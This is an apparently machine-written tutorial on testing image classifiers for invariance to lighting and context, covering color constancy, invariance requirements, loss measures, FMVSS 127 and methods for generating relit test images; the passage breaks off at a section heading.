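# Testing image classifiers for invariance to lighting and context

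## What changes in an image when the light or the surroundings change

An image classifier is a program that labels a digital image by choosing from a list of labels, such as "mug" or "bicycle". People use classifiers to sort photo collections, screen medical scans and spot faulty parts on production lines. Most users expect the label to depend only on the object, so that a mug is labelled a mug at noon or at night, on a kitchen counter or on a lawn. Testing that expectation first requires knowing how a change of light or place alters the image.

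Four photographs show the same plain gray mug, so the correct label for each is "mug". Two were taken on a kitchen counter, one in daylight and one under a warm-colored bulb. The other two were taken on a lawn, one at noon and one at dusk. For each photograph, the classifier receives three grids of numbers, which give the brightness of every pixel in red, green and blue. An image contains nothing else, as Efros (2026) tells his students in *Radiometry & Color*, so the classifier gets no separate information about the lighting or the setting. Changing from daylight to the bulb changes the numbers almost everywhere, including on the mug. If the mug moves from the counter to the lawn and the light stays much the same, most of the numbers that change are outside the mug's outline.

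### From the light to the pixel values

Two physical quantities meet at the surface of the mug. Illumination is the light falling on the scene. Reflectance is the share of that light, at each wavelength, that the surface sends back. Brainard (2002), in *Color Constancy*, writes the light that travels from the surface to the eye or camera as a product:

C(λ) = E(λ) × S(λ)

Here λ is the wavelength, E is the power of the illumination at that wavelength, and S is the mug's reflectance. Only S helps to identify the mug, because E carries no information about it. The equation assumes even light and flat, matte surfaces that all lie in one plane. Brainard concedes that no real scene meets these conditions, but the product is a good starting point.

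A camera then reduces the spectrum to three numbers. Each light-sensitive element on the sensor sits behind a red, green or blue filter, and its reading is the sum, over all visible wavelengths, of illumination times reflectance times the sensitivity of that filter. The camera estimates the two missing colors at each pixel from the neighboring pixels. Several further steps turn this raw reading into the file that a classifier receives. *Mobile Computational Photography* (Delbracio, Kelly et al., 2021) describes them in order.

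The aperture and shutter time determine how much light the sensor collects, and the gain (the ISO setting) multiplies the result. Gain cannot replace missing light, because it multiplies the noise too. *Neural Field Representations of Mobile Computational Photography* (Chugunov, 2025) describes two main sources of noise: read noise, from the electronics, and shot noise, from the random arrival of photons. Shot noise follows a Poisson distribution, so its typical size is the square root of the average photon count. A pixel that collects 10,000 photons on average varies by about 100, or 1 percent, from one exposure to the next, while a pixel that collects 100 varies by about 10, or 10 percent. A photograph of the mug at dusk can therefore be as bright on average as the one at noon but much grainier.

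Each element can also hold only a limited amount of charge. Past that limit, its reading stays at the maximum no matter how much more light arrives, which photographers call clipping.

The camera then applies white balance. It estimates how its red, green and blue channels respond to the illumination and divides each pixel's channel values by those estimates. If the estimates are right, this removes much of the light's color before a classifier receives the image. Brainard turned off automatic white balance when he photographed the same house under two kinds of daylight, presumably because it would have hidden the difference he wanted to show.

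The automatic estimate depends on whatever is in the frame. Funt and Zhu's *Laplacian of Logarithm as Illuminant-Invariant Input Space* gives the example of a panorama joined from pictures taken simultaneously by three identical cameras running the same white-balance algorithm. The three parts differ in color because each camera pointed at a slightly different part of the scene. Moving the mug to another background can therefore change the mug's own pixel values even under identical light. Automatic exposure can have a similar effect, since a bright background may lead the camera to darken the whole image.

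The camera's last steps make the picture pleasant to look at. The camera adjusts colors through lookup tables, compresses the 10 to 14 bits of the raw reading to the usual 8 (256 levels per channel), and applies a curve that brightens the dark tones. *What Else Can Fool Deep Learning?* (2019) explains that a wrong white balance is hard to repair in the finished file because these steps are not simple multiplications.

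### The diagonal model

For many purposes one can skip the spectra and describe a change of light directly in the three channels. In the diagonal model, also named after the physiologist Johannes von Kries, a change in the color of the light multiplies each channel by a factor of its own:

(R, G, B) → (aR, bG, cB)

The name comes from the matrix that does the multiplying, which has a, b and c on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

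The gray mug reflects half the light in every channel, so its reflectance is (0.5, 0.5, 0.5). Under neutral light of (1.0, 1.0, 1.0), its pixel values are also (0.5, 0.5, 0.5). Under warm light of (1.0, 0.8, 0.5), they are (0.5, 0.4, 0.25). An orange mug with reflectance (0.5, 0.4, 0.25) produces those same values under neutral light, so no computation on those three numbers can distinguish it from the gray mug under warm light. *Unsupervised Learning for Color Constancy* (2017) gives a similar example for a whole image, in which purple pixels alone could show a purple wall in white light or a white wall in purple light.

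This ambiguity can make white balance fail. Dividing (0.5, 0.4, 0.25) by (1.0, 0.8, 0.5) restores the gray mug to gray, but applying the same division to the orange mug in neutral light wrongly turns it gray too.

The rest of the image can partly help separate the light from the surface. Suppose a sheet of white paper with reflectance (0.9, 0.9, 0.9) lies next to the gray mug. Under the warm light the paper's pixel values are (0.9, 0.72, 0.45), and the ratio of mug to paper is about 0.56 in every channel, as it is under neutral light. Funt and Zhu base their method on such ratios because dividing one pixel by its neighbor cancels any factor they share. But the ratios only compare the mug with the paper. If both were orange and the light were neutral, the pixel values would be the same. Brainard concludes that no visual system can separate light from surface in every possible scene, only in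 a restricted set, such as the scenes likely to occur.

### Where the model breaks down

The model is exact only for a sensor whose channels each respond to a single wavelength. Real filters pass broad bands, so two surfaces with identical pixel values under one light can differ under another, and no single set of three factors fits both. Lookup tables and camera makers' own tone curves also introduce errors, more than the curve applied at the end of the camera's processing does. If that final curve were a pure power curve with exponent 1/2.2, it would only change a factor of 0.5 to a factor of about 0.73.

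Scenes with several lights are more complicated. Outdoors, sun and sky together light the open ground, while skylight alone lights the shadows, as *Pixel-wise Orthogonal Decomposition for Color Illumination Invariant and Shadow-free Image* (2014) points out. Skylight is bluer than sunlight, so a shadow crossing the mug lowers the red channel more than the blue, and the shaded and sunlit parts of the mug need different sets of factors.

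The model does not account for highlights, because it only multiplies each channel and highlights add light. A glazed mug mirrors some of the light at its surface, and this mirrored part has the color of the light source, not of the mug. Van de Sande, Gevers and Snoek (2008), in *Evaluation of Color Descriptors for Object and Scene Recognition*, describe an extension, the diagonal-offset model, which adds a constant to each channel after the multiplication. Under this extended model, highlights can distinguish the gray mug under warm light from the orange mug under neutral light, even though their matte parts matched exactly. If the glaze mirrors 0.4 of the light, the highlight reads (0.9, 0.72, 0.45) on the gray mug and (0.9, 0.8, 0.65) on the orange one. *Image color correction, enhancement, and editing* (2021) calls the color of highlights the best cue to the color of the light under this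 kind of model.

Clipping, by contrast, permanently destroys information. Doubling the exposure on the white paper under the warm light should give values of (1.8, 1.44, 0.9), but the sensor cannot record values above 1.0, so it records (1.0, 1.0, 0.9). The warm cast is nearly gone, and division cannot restore it.

### Kinds of lighting change

"A change of lighting" covers at least four different things, and a classifier that copes with one need not cope with the others.

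Changing the intensity of the light scales all three color channels by the same factor, while changing its color scales them by different factors. Apart from clipping and noise, both changes can leave the pattern of edges mostly intact.

Changing the direction of the light changes which parts of an object are bright and which are dark. If the lamp moves, the bright side of the mug can become the dark side. Brainard gives the example of a computer-rendered room in which the visible sides of a cube have the same reflectance but send quite different light to the viewer, because each side faces the lamps at a different angle. Funt and Zhu describe pairs of photographs, one lit only by a flash and the other only by the light already in the room, in which the highlights appear in different places and some shadows disappear.

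A cast shadow adds an edge that is not the boundary of any object. Van de Sande and colleagues class shadows with changes of intensity, which is reasonable indoors under a single type of lamp. Under a blue sky, however, a shadow changes both intensity and color, and only in part of the image.

Brainard also makes a distinction that matters for testing, between light that changes from one viewing of a scene to another and light that varies within a single scene. Photographs of the mug at noon and at dusk illustrate the first, and a single photograph of a mug half in shadow illustrates the second. He warns that success at handling one may have little to do with success at handling the other, because the second seems to require dividing the image into regions of common light.

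### Kinds of context change

Context here means everything in the image other than the object to be named. A tester can vary its parts separately. Background texture is the fine pattern behind the object, such as wood grain or grass. Scene type is the kind of place, such as a kitchen, street or beach. Co-occurring objects are the other things in view, such as a kettle or a spoon.

These parts are correlated in the world. Oliva and Torralba, in *The role of context in object recognition*, show this by averaging hundreds of photographs, each shifted and scaled so that the same type of object sits in the center. A monitor and a table appear around the average keyboard, though nobody selected the pictures for containing either. A ground plane appears around the average fire hydrant. Position, size and pose are also informative. A keyboard usually sits below a monitor, and a car usually points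 along the street. One of their pictures shows a street scene with two blobs of the same shape, one rotated by 90 degrees, and viewers report seeing a car and a pedestrian.

Oliva and Torralba also review work in which a program recognizes the type of scene from coarse, texture-like statistics of the whole image, without identifying individual objects. Such a program can still recognize a kitchen after the kettle is removed from the image.

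Moving an object to a new place usually changes the light on it too. When a photographer carries a mug from indoors onto grass, the sun replaces the bulb, and the grass reflects greenish light onto the mug's underside. If the classifier then gives a different label, the tester cannot tell from the two photographs whether the light or the surroundings caused the change.

### What the classifier learned from

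A modern classifier learns from labeled examples. Much of this research uses ImageNet, whose standard version has about 1.2 million training images and 50,000 validation images in 1,000 classes. The classifier gives every label a score and predicts the label with the highest score. Top-1 accuracy is the share of test images for which that prediction is correct.

The training distribution is the mix of images and labels from which the training set is drawn, including which objects occur, in what light and places, and how often. Distribution shift means that the images the classifier receives in use come from a different mix. *Lighting-Aware Representation Learning under Controllable Lighting Variation* (Zhu, Pochimireddy and colleagues, 2026) treats an image as the outcome of two factors, the content of the scene and its illumination. If training photographs of mugs come mostly from bright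 kitchens and the camera is later used in a dim garage, the illumination has shifted even if the mugs are the same. But a change of light is not always a distribution shift. Even if the training set includes many photographs of kitchens at noon and in the evening, the classifier may label the same mug differently at those two times.

Four families of models are relevant here. Convolutional networks slide small learned filters across the image and combine the results layer by layer. Vision transformers cut the image into patches and compute how much weight to give every other patch when processing each one. Image-text models such as CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learn from pictures paired with captions and classify an image by finding the phrase that fits it best, such as "a photo of a mug". Vision-language models connect an image-processing network to a large language model and answer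 questions about the image in ordinary sentences.

### Invariance, constancy and robustness

Invariance, constancy and robustness have different meanings, though people often use the words interchangeably. Invariance means that a stated output stays the same under a stated change of the input, and it can be written as an exact requirement. Constancy is the vision-science term for perceiving a property of an object, such as its surface color, as stable while the light or the view changes. It comes in degrees, which Brainard expresses as an index from 0 to 1. Robustness is how well task performance holds up, usually on average over a test set, when the inputs differ from the training data.

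A crude program for sorting mugs by color shows how invariance, constancy and robustness differ. It labels a mug gray if the three channel values are equal and orange if red is well above blue. Its criterion is invariant because the same pixel values count as gray at noon and under the warm bulb. For the same reason, the program has no constancy. Under the bulb the gray mug has pixel values of (0.5, 0.4, 0.25), so the program labels it orange. Brainard makes a matching point about people who adjust a patch until it looks gray. A person with no constancy would settle on the same light in every scene, while a person with perfect constancy would shift the setting along with the illumination. Suppose the program's maker tuned it on photographs in neutral light, and a shop then runs it on a hundred gray mugs, two of them under a warm bulb. It labels 98 correctly, so it looks robust on average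 even though it still has no constancy.

Invariance of the label is easier to achieve than color constancy. A program that only has to answer "mug" can convert every photograph to grayscale and largely ignore the color of the light. Van de Sande and colleagues credit SIFT, an older hand-designed summary of local edge directions, with invariance to light color because it uses grayscale images. This is only approximately right, because a change in light color can change which edges appear in grayscale. A red surface of (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) and a blue one of (0.2, 0.2, 0.6) have the same average brightness under neutral light, so a grayscale image made by averaging the channels has no edge between them. Under the warm light their averages are about 0.29 and 0.22, and an edge appears. Even when the label stays the same, such a program has no color constancy, because it discards the surface color along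 with the color of the light.

A system can have constancy and still respond to changes in the light. In *Perceptual Constancy*, Cohen gives the example of an unpainted ceramic cup in uneven light. The cup looks uniform in color, yet anyone can see where the shaded part begins, so the viewer registers both the constant surface and the change in light. A classifier could in principle do the same. Zhu and colleagues train a network with two outputs, one that groups images by what they show and one that groups them by how they are lit. The network thus keeps information about the light while it learns to recognize the same content under different lights.

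## Stating what must stay the same

Before taking any photographs, a tester has to write down four things: the output that must stay the same, what will change, the range of that change, and the loss the user will tolerate. "The classifier copes with poor light" specifies none of these, so no result could contradict it. A usable requirement for the gray mug would be "When the lamp over the counter dims from 500 lux to 50, the top label stays 'mug' for at least 98% of the mugs that the classifier labels correctly at 500 lux." Lux is the unit for light falling on a surface, and a well-lit desk gets about 500.

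The tester should fix the lighting range before running the test, because it is easy to adjust the range once the results are in. If a classifier starts to fail when the light drops to 80 lux, it would appear to pass a test with a lower limit of 100 lux.

### Which output to hold fixed

Most classifiers rescale their scores to add up to 1, and people call the top label's score the confidence. Suppose the scores for the mug at noon are 0.90 for "mug", 0.06 for "bowl" and 0.04 for "vase", and at dusk they are 0.50, 0.20 and 0.30. The top label is unchanged, but "vase" now ranks above "bowl", and the confidence has dropped by 0.40. Whether the classifier passes depends on whether the requirement is for the top label, the ranking or the confidence to stay the same.

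The top label is the natural thing to hold constant when a machine acts on the label alone, as a sorting arm does. It is a coarse measure, because a classifier can lose much of its confidence and still pass if the top label stays the same, but fail if a tiny shift reverses the order of two nearly equal top scores. The ranking matters more when a person picks from a short list of suggestions.

It is usually a mistake to make the test stricter by requiring the confidence to stay fixed, because darkness removes information. Suppose mugs and bowls are equally common and, seen from one side, differ in only one pixel, which the mug's handle makes 5 percent darker. If the pixel collects 10,000 photons, shot noise is about 1 percent, so the difference is five times the noise. The best possible rule puts its cut-off halfway between the two expected brightnesses and is right about 99 percent of the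 time. With 100 photons, the noise is about 10 percent, the difference is only half the noise, and the same rule is right about 60 percent of the time. A classifier that still reports 99 percent confidence in that light is overconfident.

Real classifiers pool many pixels, so they stay accurate longer as the light fades. In complete darkness, however, the image contains only sensor noise, and the confidence in "mug" should fall to the share of mugs among the objects in use. Calibration at each light level is therefore a better requirement than fixed confidence. For example, about 80 percent of the answers given with 80 percent confidence should be right, both at noon and at dusk. Fixed confidence is reasonable only when the change destroys no information, such as when software halves every value in a high-precision file.

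A tester can also compare the network's internal representation, the list of numbers from which its last layer computes the scores. This is the strictest choice, because if the representation stays the same, so do the scores, the ranking and the label. Requiring it to stay the same is rarely a good pass criterion, since that would fail the two-output network of Zhu and colleagues, which deliberately keeps information about the light, and a classifier whose last layer does not use the numbers that changed. Comparing representations is more useful for finding where in a network a change of light starts to matter.

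### The requirement as an equation

A classifier f is invariant to a set of changes when

f(T(x)) = f(x) for every T in the set

Here x is an image, T(x) is the changed image, and f(x) is whichever output the tester chose. *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, Hassani and Pappas, 2020) adds a setting δ that controls the change, so invariance means that f(T(x, δ)) = f(x) for any δ. The paper contrasts this with equivariance, f(T(x, δ)) = T(f(x), δ), where the output changes in the same way as the input. A program that draws a box around the mug should be equivariant to shifts, because the box should move when the mug does.

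The equation does not include the correct answer, so a program that answers "mug" to every image satisfies it. It also does not limit the total change to an image. Suppose T darkens an image by 10 percent and the equation holds for every possible image. It then also holds for the darkened image, so T can be applied repeatedly and the label must stay the same. After fifty rounds, only about 0.5 percent of the light is left. A sensible requirement therefore limits the total change relative to a fixed set of reference photographs.

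### Average loss and worst-case loss

Real classifiers do not satisfy the equation exactly, so the tester must decide how to add up the failures. Robey and colleagues start from what they call a model of natural variation, G(x, δ). It takes an image x and a setting δ and returns the same scene under other conditions, such as dimmer light or heavier snow. The set of allowed settings is Δ. A loss ℓ measures how wrong an answer is; in the simplest case it is 0 for a right label and 1 for a wrong one. With y for the correct label and E for an average, the two ways of adding up are:

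average loss = E over (x, y) of [ E over δ of ℓ(G(x, δ), y) ]

worst-case loss = E over (x, y) of [ max over δ in Δ of ℓ(G(x, δ), y) ]

Suppose two classifiers each label photos of 100 mugs at ten light levels. The first mislabels the same ten mugs at every level and gets the rest right. The second mislabels every mug at exactly one level. Both have an average loss of 0.1, but the worst-case loss, which scores each mug at its worst light level, is 0.1 for the first classifier and 1 for the second. The second is useless to anyone who needs the label to stay correct as the light changes over an evening, but it works well for someone who takes several pictures at different light levels and uses the majority label.

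The average depends on how often each light level occurs, which the tester has to know or guess. For the worst case, the tester needs only the limits of Δ, but the result depends heavily on them. Adding a single pitch-dark setting can push it close to 1 for any classifier.

Finding the worst case is also hard. In training, Robey and colleagues approximate it either by adjusting δ in small steps that increase the loss, or by trying k random settings and keeping the one with the highest total loss for a batch of images. Choosing one setting per batch is fine for training but can understate the worst case for a single image. Any random search can also miss failures. If a classifier fails in 5 percent of the range, twenty random settings will miss the failure 36 percent of the time.

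*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) includes a method called probabilistically robust learning, which balances average and worst-case performance. A written requirement can strike a similar balance by requiring the right label at, say, 95 percent of the light settings for each mug, so that a few unusual settings do not determine the result. The dissertation also covers certification against real-world shifts, which uses a proof instead of sampling.

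### A learned change of brightness

Sometimes G is simple enough to write down. For example, Robey and colleagues change the background of images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, by giving a chosen color to every pixel whose value is 12 or less out of 255.

Brightness in photographs of traffic signs is harder, because less light does more than scale the pixel values, so the researchers learned G from examples. The method needs a group of photographs from each condition, but the same sign doesn't have to appear in both. An image-translation network called MUNIT learns to turn images from one group into plausible images from the other. It separates an image into its content and a nuisance part of eight numbers, each between 0 and 1, and changing those numbers produces the sign at other brightness levels. The researchers then trained classifiers on both the generated and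 the original images. Their tests on conditions unlike the training data included brightness changes on traffic signs. Across all these tests, they report accuracy gains as large as 20 to 30 percentage points over the best existing classifiers. Those are the largest gains across many datasets, so the gain for signs in poor light may be smaller.

When G is learned from unpaired groups, the goal is only that the generated images, taken together, resemble the target group. A G that swapped 30 km/h signs with 80 km/h signs could meet that goal if both were equally common. Separating content from nuisance discourages such swaps, but the goal does not rule them out. This matters for testing because the loss formula would still use the old label y after a swap.

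### Changing the world instead of the file

*Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (2021) offers a definition that starts from the scene. Let X(z) be the image that would have resulted if some factor, such as the lamp, had the value z and everything else had been left alone. A classifier is counterfactually invariant to the lamp when

f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for every pair of values z and z′

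Dimming the lamp differs in practice from editing a file because it also adds noise and may alter the camera's exposure and white balance. X(z) includes all these effects. Two photographs of the same mug, taken with only the lamp changed, come close to such a pair.

Most photo collections contain no second photograph of the same object in different lighting. The paper therefore derives consequences of counterfactual invariance that are measurable in ordinary data and trains classifiers to satisfy them, though this achieves the invariance only in part. Suppose a collection shows the same mix of mugs by day and by night. An invariant classifier would label photographs "mug" equally often in both settings. Equal rates don't prove invariance, however, because a classifier could recognize 90 of 100 mugs in each setting but miss a different ten each time. If the mix of mugs differs between day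 and night, comparing the rates doesn't test invariance at all. More generally, according to the paper, a method designed for one causal structure (which factors influence which) may do badly under another.

### Checking that the label survives

All these formulas assume that the correct answer is the same before and after the change, which needs checking. Photographing the same object twice ensures that the object hasn't changed, but not that it is recognizable in both pictures. A mug in a dark cupboard is still a mug, but nobody could tell from the picture. The tester has to decide whether the correct label is what the object is or what a careful viewer could make out.

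Human relabeling tests whether a change preserves the correct label. The tester shows the changed images, in random order and without the originals, to people who do not know the recorded labels, and lets them answer "can't tell". If they agree on a different label, the change has altered what the image shows. If most cannot tell, the change has probably removed too much information, and "unknown" may be the best answer a classifier could give. The check can err in both directions, because a file can hold differences too faint for people to see, and people guess from the surroundings just as classifiers do.

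Some cases need a decision that no panel can supply.

A program that judges the ripeness of bananas by color should give a banana the same label when the lamp changes, because its ripeness hasn't changed. But an unripe banana under a warm bulb can have the same pixel values as a riper one in neutral light. Requiring invariance to light color is therefore reasonable only if the image contains something to judge the light by, such as a white card. Without one, the tester should use the same lamp for every image.

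A program that sorts webcam pictures into day and night has to tell them apart by their lighting, so invariance to illumination would make it useless. Its maker might still want it to be invariant to which street is in view.

A toy car on a real road raises the same problem for context. The car is plainly a toy when photographed up close on a kitchen table, but on asphalt, with nothing to show its size, the same pixels look like a full-sized car. If "car" means a vehicle that can carry people, the correct label is "toy" in both photographs, but most viewers would mislabel the second. The tester can add a "toy" class, put an object of known size in the frame, or leave toys out. Even if the correct label stays the same, it is a separate question whether a classifier is at fault for changing its answer.

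### When a classifier ignores too much

A classifier can also fail by keeping its answer when the right answer has changed, which researchers call excessive invariance. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) showed that they could alter the class-specific content of almost any image in MNIST or ImageNet without changing a network's hidden activations, the numbers in its internal layers. They attribute this partly to cross-entropy, the standard training loss, which does too little to prevent it. This is another reason to be wary of using a stable representation as the criterion for passing a test.

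Training for invariance can make a classifier more likely to miss changes that should alter its answer. Much robustness research concerns changes that people hardly notice, with a limit on how far pixel values may move. The classifier should keep its answer within that limit. Jacobsen (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, found that classifiers trained to do this were more vulnerable than those without this training to changes that alter the correct label but not the prediction.

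In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) asked human labelers to check whether small changes to images preserved their class. Some models were provably robust to these changes, meaning that a proof guaranteed their answers would stay the same. The labelers said that the changes had altered the class, so the guaranteed answers were wrong. Tramèr and colleagues trace such classifiers to features in standard datasets that predict the label too robustly, which lets a classifier rely on them and ignore other evidence.

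The reasoning behind these experiments applies to lighting, but their error rates do not, because they used limited pixel changes. A warm-cast edit can give the gray mug the same pixel values as the orange one. If a color-naming program receives only the mug's pixels and must keep its answer under that edit, it must give the same color name for both mugs.

Every invariance test needs a matching sensitivity test, which uses pairs of images with different correct answers. A tester who dims the lamp on a mug should also replace the mug with a bowl under the dimmed lamp and check that the label changes. Sensitivity tests catch a program that always answers "mug", which would pass every invariance test.

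### A legal requirement with stated light levels

United States rules on automatic emergency braking are a legal example of such a requirement. *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, usually called FMVSS 127, is in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR). Among other things, it requires a car to brake by itself in time to avoid touching a pedestrian mannequin.

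Daylight tests require at least 2,000 lux on the road surface, and dark tests allow at most 0.2 lux, not counting the car's own headlights. In one test, the mannequin crosses from the right at 5 km/h while the car approaches at 10 to 60 km/h. Testers run it in daylight, in the dark with low beams, and in the dark with high beams. The standard allows no contact under any of these three conditions. It has no tests between 0.2 and 2,000 lux, a ten-thousandfold range that includes dusk and most lit streets. A child stepping out from behind parked cars appears only in the daylight tests.

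The standard also has a counterpart to the sensitivity test. In separate tests, a car drives at 80 km/h over a steel plate and between two parked vehicles, and its system must not add braking of 0.25 g or more (a quarter of the acceleration of gravity) to the driver's own. Both tests take place in daylight, so a system that braked needlessly at night could still pass. Testers also may not drive beneath bridges or gantries. This is a pity, because truckers have complained that the shadows of overpasses set off false braking, as the trucking news outlet Land Line reports in *NHTSA*. Their complaints concern heavy trucks, which this standard does not cover.

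FMVSS 127 tests a whole vehicle, including its sensors, headlights and brakes, so a pass does not establish that any classifier inside the car is invariant to light. A car with radar might pass even if its camera software missed the mannequin, and a car with excellent software might fail because its headlights were weak.

The rule dates from May 2024 and applies to most cars made from September 1, 2029. Carmakers challenged it in court, and the case has been on hold since February 2025, according to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*. On November 24, 2026, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which issued the rule, proposed moving the date to September 1, 2031. The proposal is open to public comment, although the headline of NHTSA's announcement, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, makes the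 delay sound final. The agency says that in preliminary tests, 2025 models had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. The announcement mentions changes to speed tolerances and malfunction checks, but none to the lux limits.

### A requirement for warehouse parts

A warehouse wants a camera above a packing bench to identify the part on a tray. Some fittings come in steel and brass, so color matters, and each tray has a white strip along one edge to show the color of the light. The table gives the light's color in kelvin (K), from 2,700 K for a yellowish household bulb to 6,500 K for bluish daylight. The figures are invented, and a real warehouse would base them on the cost of shipping a wrong part.

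| Entry | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Output | The top label, from 40 part types plus "no part" and "unknown". Confidence may fall in dim light but must stay calibrated at each light level. |
| Reference condition | 500 lux, 4,000 K, gray tray. |
| Changes and range | Light of 50, 200, 500 and 1,000 lux; 2,700, 4,000 and 6,500 K; gray, brown and blue trays. Camera position and the part's pose stay fixed. |
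| Test photographs | Ten specimens of each part type in all 36 combinations: 14,400 photographs. |
| Label check | Three packers label a random 1,000 of the changed photographs without seeing the stock record. If two of the three cannot name the part in more than 2 percent of them, the warehouse narrows the range and repeats the check. |
| Tolerated loss | Of the 400 specimens, at most 4 on average go from a correct label to any other answer, including "unknown", and at most 12 in any single condition. |
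| Below 50 lux | "Unknown" is acceptable. The classifier names a wrong part in at most 1 photograph in 100. |
| Sensitivity test | In all 36 conditions, testers swap each steel fitting for its brass twin and each 6 mm bolt for an 8 mm one. The classifier labels both members correctly in at least 97 percent of pairs, and it labels an empty tray "no part". |
| Not covered | Damaged or overlapping parts, shadows across the tray, and two kinds of lamp at once. |

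## Making test images that differ only in lighting

To meet the warehouse's requirement, a tester needs 14,400 photographs taken under measured lamps. Editing existing pictures is far cheaper and leaves the object and background unchanged. But an edit only imitates light, so a classifier can fail on edited images yet handle real changes in lighting, or the reverse. Several other methods fall between a simple edit and a photograph under a real lamp, and each produces errors that a tester can learn to spot in the images.

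### Editing the pixels

Hendrycks and Dietterich released the best-known set of edited test images, ImageNet-C, in 2019. They applied 15 kinds of damage, each at five strengths, to the ImageNet validation photographs, including blur, noise and fog. They combined a classifier's error rates into a score called the mean corruption error. Two of the edits, brightness and contrast, resemble a change of light. The brightness edit adds a constant to the brightness of every pixel, and the contrast edit moves every pixel's value toward the image's average.

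Making a real lamp brighter multiplies pixel values instead of adding to them. Suppose the gray mug has a value of 0.5 and the white paper beside it 0.9. A stronger lamp keeps the ratio between them at 0.56 until the paper reaches the maximum value of 1.0. Adding 0.3 raises the mug to 0.8 and the paper to 1.0, so the ratio rises to 0.8. A dark crevice at 0.1 rises to 0.4, four times its old value, which is why strongly brightened images have milky gray shadows. The contrast edit looks more like haze or a dirty lens than a change in lighting. ImageNet-C also has no edit that only dims the picture, so it gives little evidence about how classifiers perform at dusk.

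Multiplying every value by 0.1 comes closer to dusk, provided the tester first undoes the camera's tone curve. But this shrinks the noise along with the brightness. In light that is really ten times dimmer, shot noise would be about three times larger relative to the brightness. The edited image therefore has too little noise, and in an 8-bit file it also has too few brightness levels, which show up as bands on smooth surfaces when someone brightens the image again.

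For changes of color, Afifi and Brown (2019) simulated a camera that has chosen the wrong white balance. They learned the edit from raw photographs, each processed with several white-balance settings, so it follows the camera's own color processing better than scaling the red, green and blue channels would. They found that white-balance errors lower the accuracy of standard networks. The edit changes the camera's correction for the light but not the light in the scene, so shadows and highlights stay where they were, and sunlit and shaded parts of the mug shift color together even if a real change of light would affect only one of them.

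Baek, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, tested whether training on digitally edited images helps a classifier handle real changes in light and exposure. They further trained ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, on a small set of ImageNet photographs. Adding heavy digital edits to this training raised accuracy on ImageNet-C, a set of digitally edited test images, from 51.0 to 57.4 percent. On real photographs taken with varied light and camera settings, accuracy fell from 49.6 to 49.1 percent. When they instead replaced half of the training images with photographs of that kind, accuracy on the real photographs rose to 55.8 percent. Some of this gain may be specific to the equipment, because the training and test photographs showed the same screen through the same camera. Still, the digital edits improved accuracy on ImageNet-C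 but not on real photographs, so a good ImageNet-C score is weak evidence that a classifier can handle real changes in light.

### Rendering the scene

Rendering starts from a three-dimensional model, so the tester can move a lamp and let software compute the new shading and shadows. The rest of the scene stays the same, so two images differ only in what the tester changed. Bordes and colleagues used a video-game engine to make PUG (Photorealistic Unreal Graphics) in 2023. One part of PUG places objects from ImageNet classes in rendered surroundings and varies one factor at a time, including the lighting.

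Jin, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *RoboLight* that rendering light accurately requires precise geometry and calibrated materials, which the object models in robot simulators rarely have. If the model of a glazed mug isn't glossy enough, for example, moving the lamp changes the rendered mug's appearance less than it would change a real mug's.

Errors caused by rendering often appear before the lighting changes. Suppose a classifier recognizes 95 percent of photographed mugs but only 70 percent of rendered mugs under the same plain lighting. The rendering is already reducing accuracy, so a further drop in dim rendered light may be a poor guide to performance in real dim light.

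### Relighting a photograph with a generative model

In generative relighting, an image-generating model redraws an existing photograph to match a description of new lighting. The method needs no three-dimensional model of the scene, and it can produce effects that simple edits cannot, such as the glow of a neon sign from one side. But the model redraws the whole image, including the parts that should stay the same.

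*PractiLight* (Erel, Dabral and colleagues, 2025) explains why this is hard to prevent. Light affects the whole image, from broad shading to the sharp edges of shadows, so a program cannot just freeze the fine detail and change the rest. The system estimates the scene's depth, builds a rough 3D surface from it, and computes where light from a new lamp would fall. It then steers the image generator toward that pattern while other components preserve the object's appearance and edges. Preserving edges may also keep an old shadow that should have moved. A last step matches the colors to those of the original picture, so the system is a poor choice for testing changes in the color of the light.

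In *Consistent Feature Transport for Image Relighting*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) built a set of 34,695 pairs of portraits before and after relighting. Commercial image generators produced the candidates from written descriptions of the light. Three other models then checked whether the light matched the description, whether the face, pose and background had stayed the same, and whether shading and shadows were physically consistent. The researchers kept only the pairs that passed every check by all three models, then made a final selection by hand.

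A tester can use this procedure for mugs, but the judging models may make the same mistakes as the classifier under test. The filter may also remove images with the most difficult lighting more often than others, because generators are more likely to fail on them. The remaining images would then make the classifier look better than it is.

The tester can check texture more directly by dividing the relit picture by the original, pixel by pixel in linear values. On a matte surface, this cancels the reflectance and leaves the change in light, which should vary smoothly except at shadow edges and folds in the object. If the logo on a mug is visible in the divided image, the generator has redrawn the logo. The tester should leave out glossy highlights and clipped areas, because the reflectance doesn't cancel there.

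To check that relighting has preserved the mug's identity, the tester can show people relit pairs mixed with pairs of similar but different mugs and ask which pairs show a single object. If people often take a relit pair for two mugs, the relighting has changed too much. The tester can also ask the generator to redraw the photograph under its original light. Any label changes then come from the redrawing alone, and the tester can compare how often they occur with how often labels change under new light.

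Plausibility is harder to score. Zhang and colleagues report several measures of how closely a relit picture matches a target picture. On one, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, their best system reaches 23.5 decibels, or a typical pixel error of about 7 percent of the full brightness range. But the targets also came from image generators, so a perfect score would mean only that the system matched another model's output. Erel and colleagues emphasize that people preferred their results for lighting quality and preservation of identity, but people can prefer a picture whose shadows are physically wrong. Neither approach provides an agreed standard for when relighting is plausible enough to use in a test. For now, relit images are more useful for finding possible failures, which the tester can then confirm under a real lamp.

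### Night photographs are real but not paired

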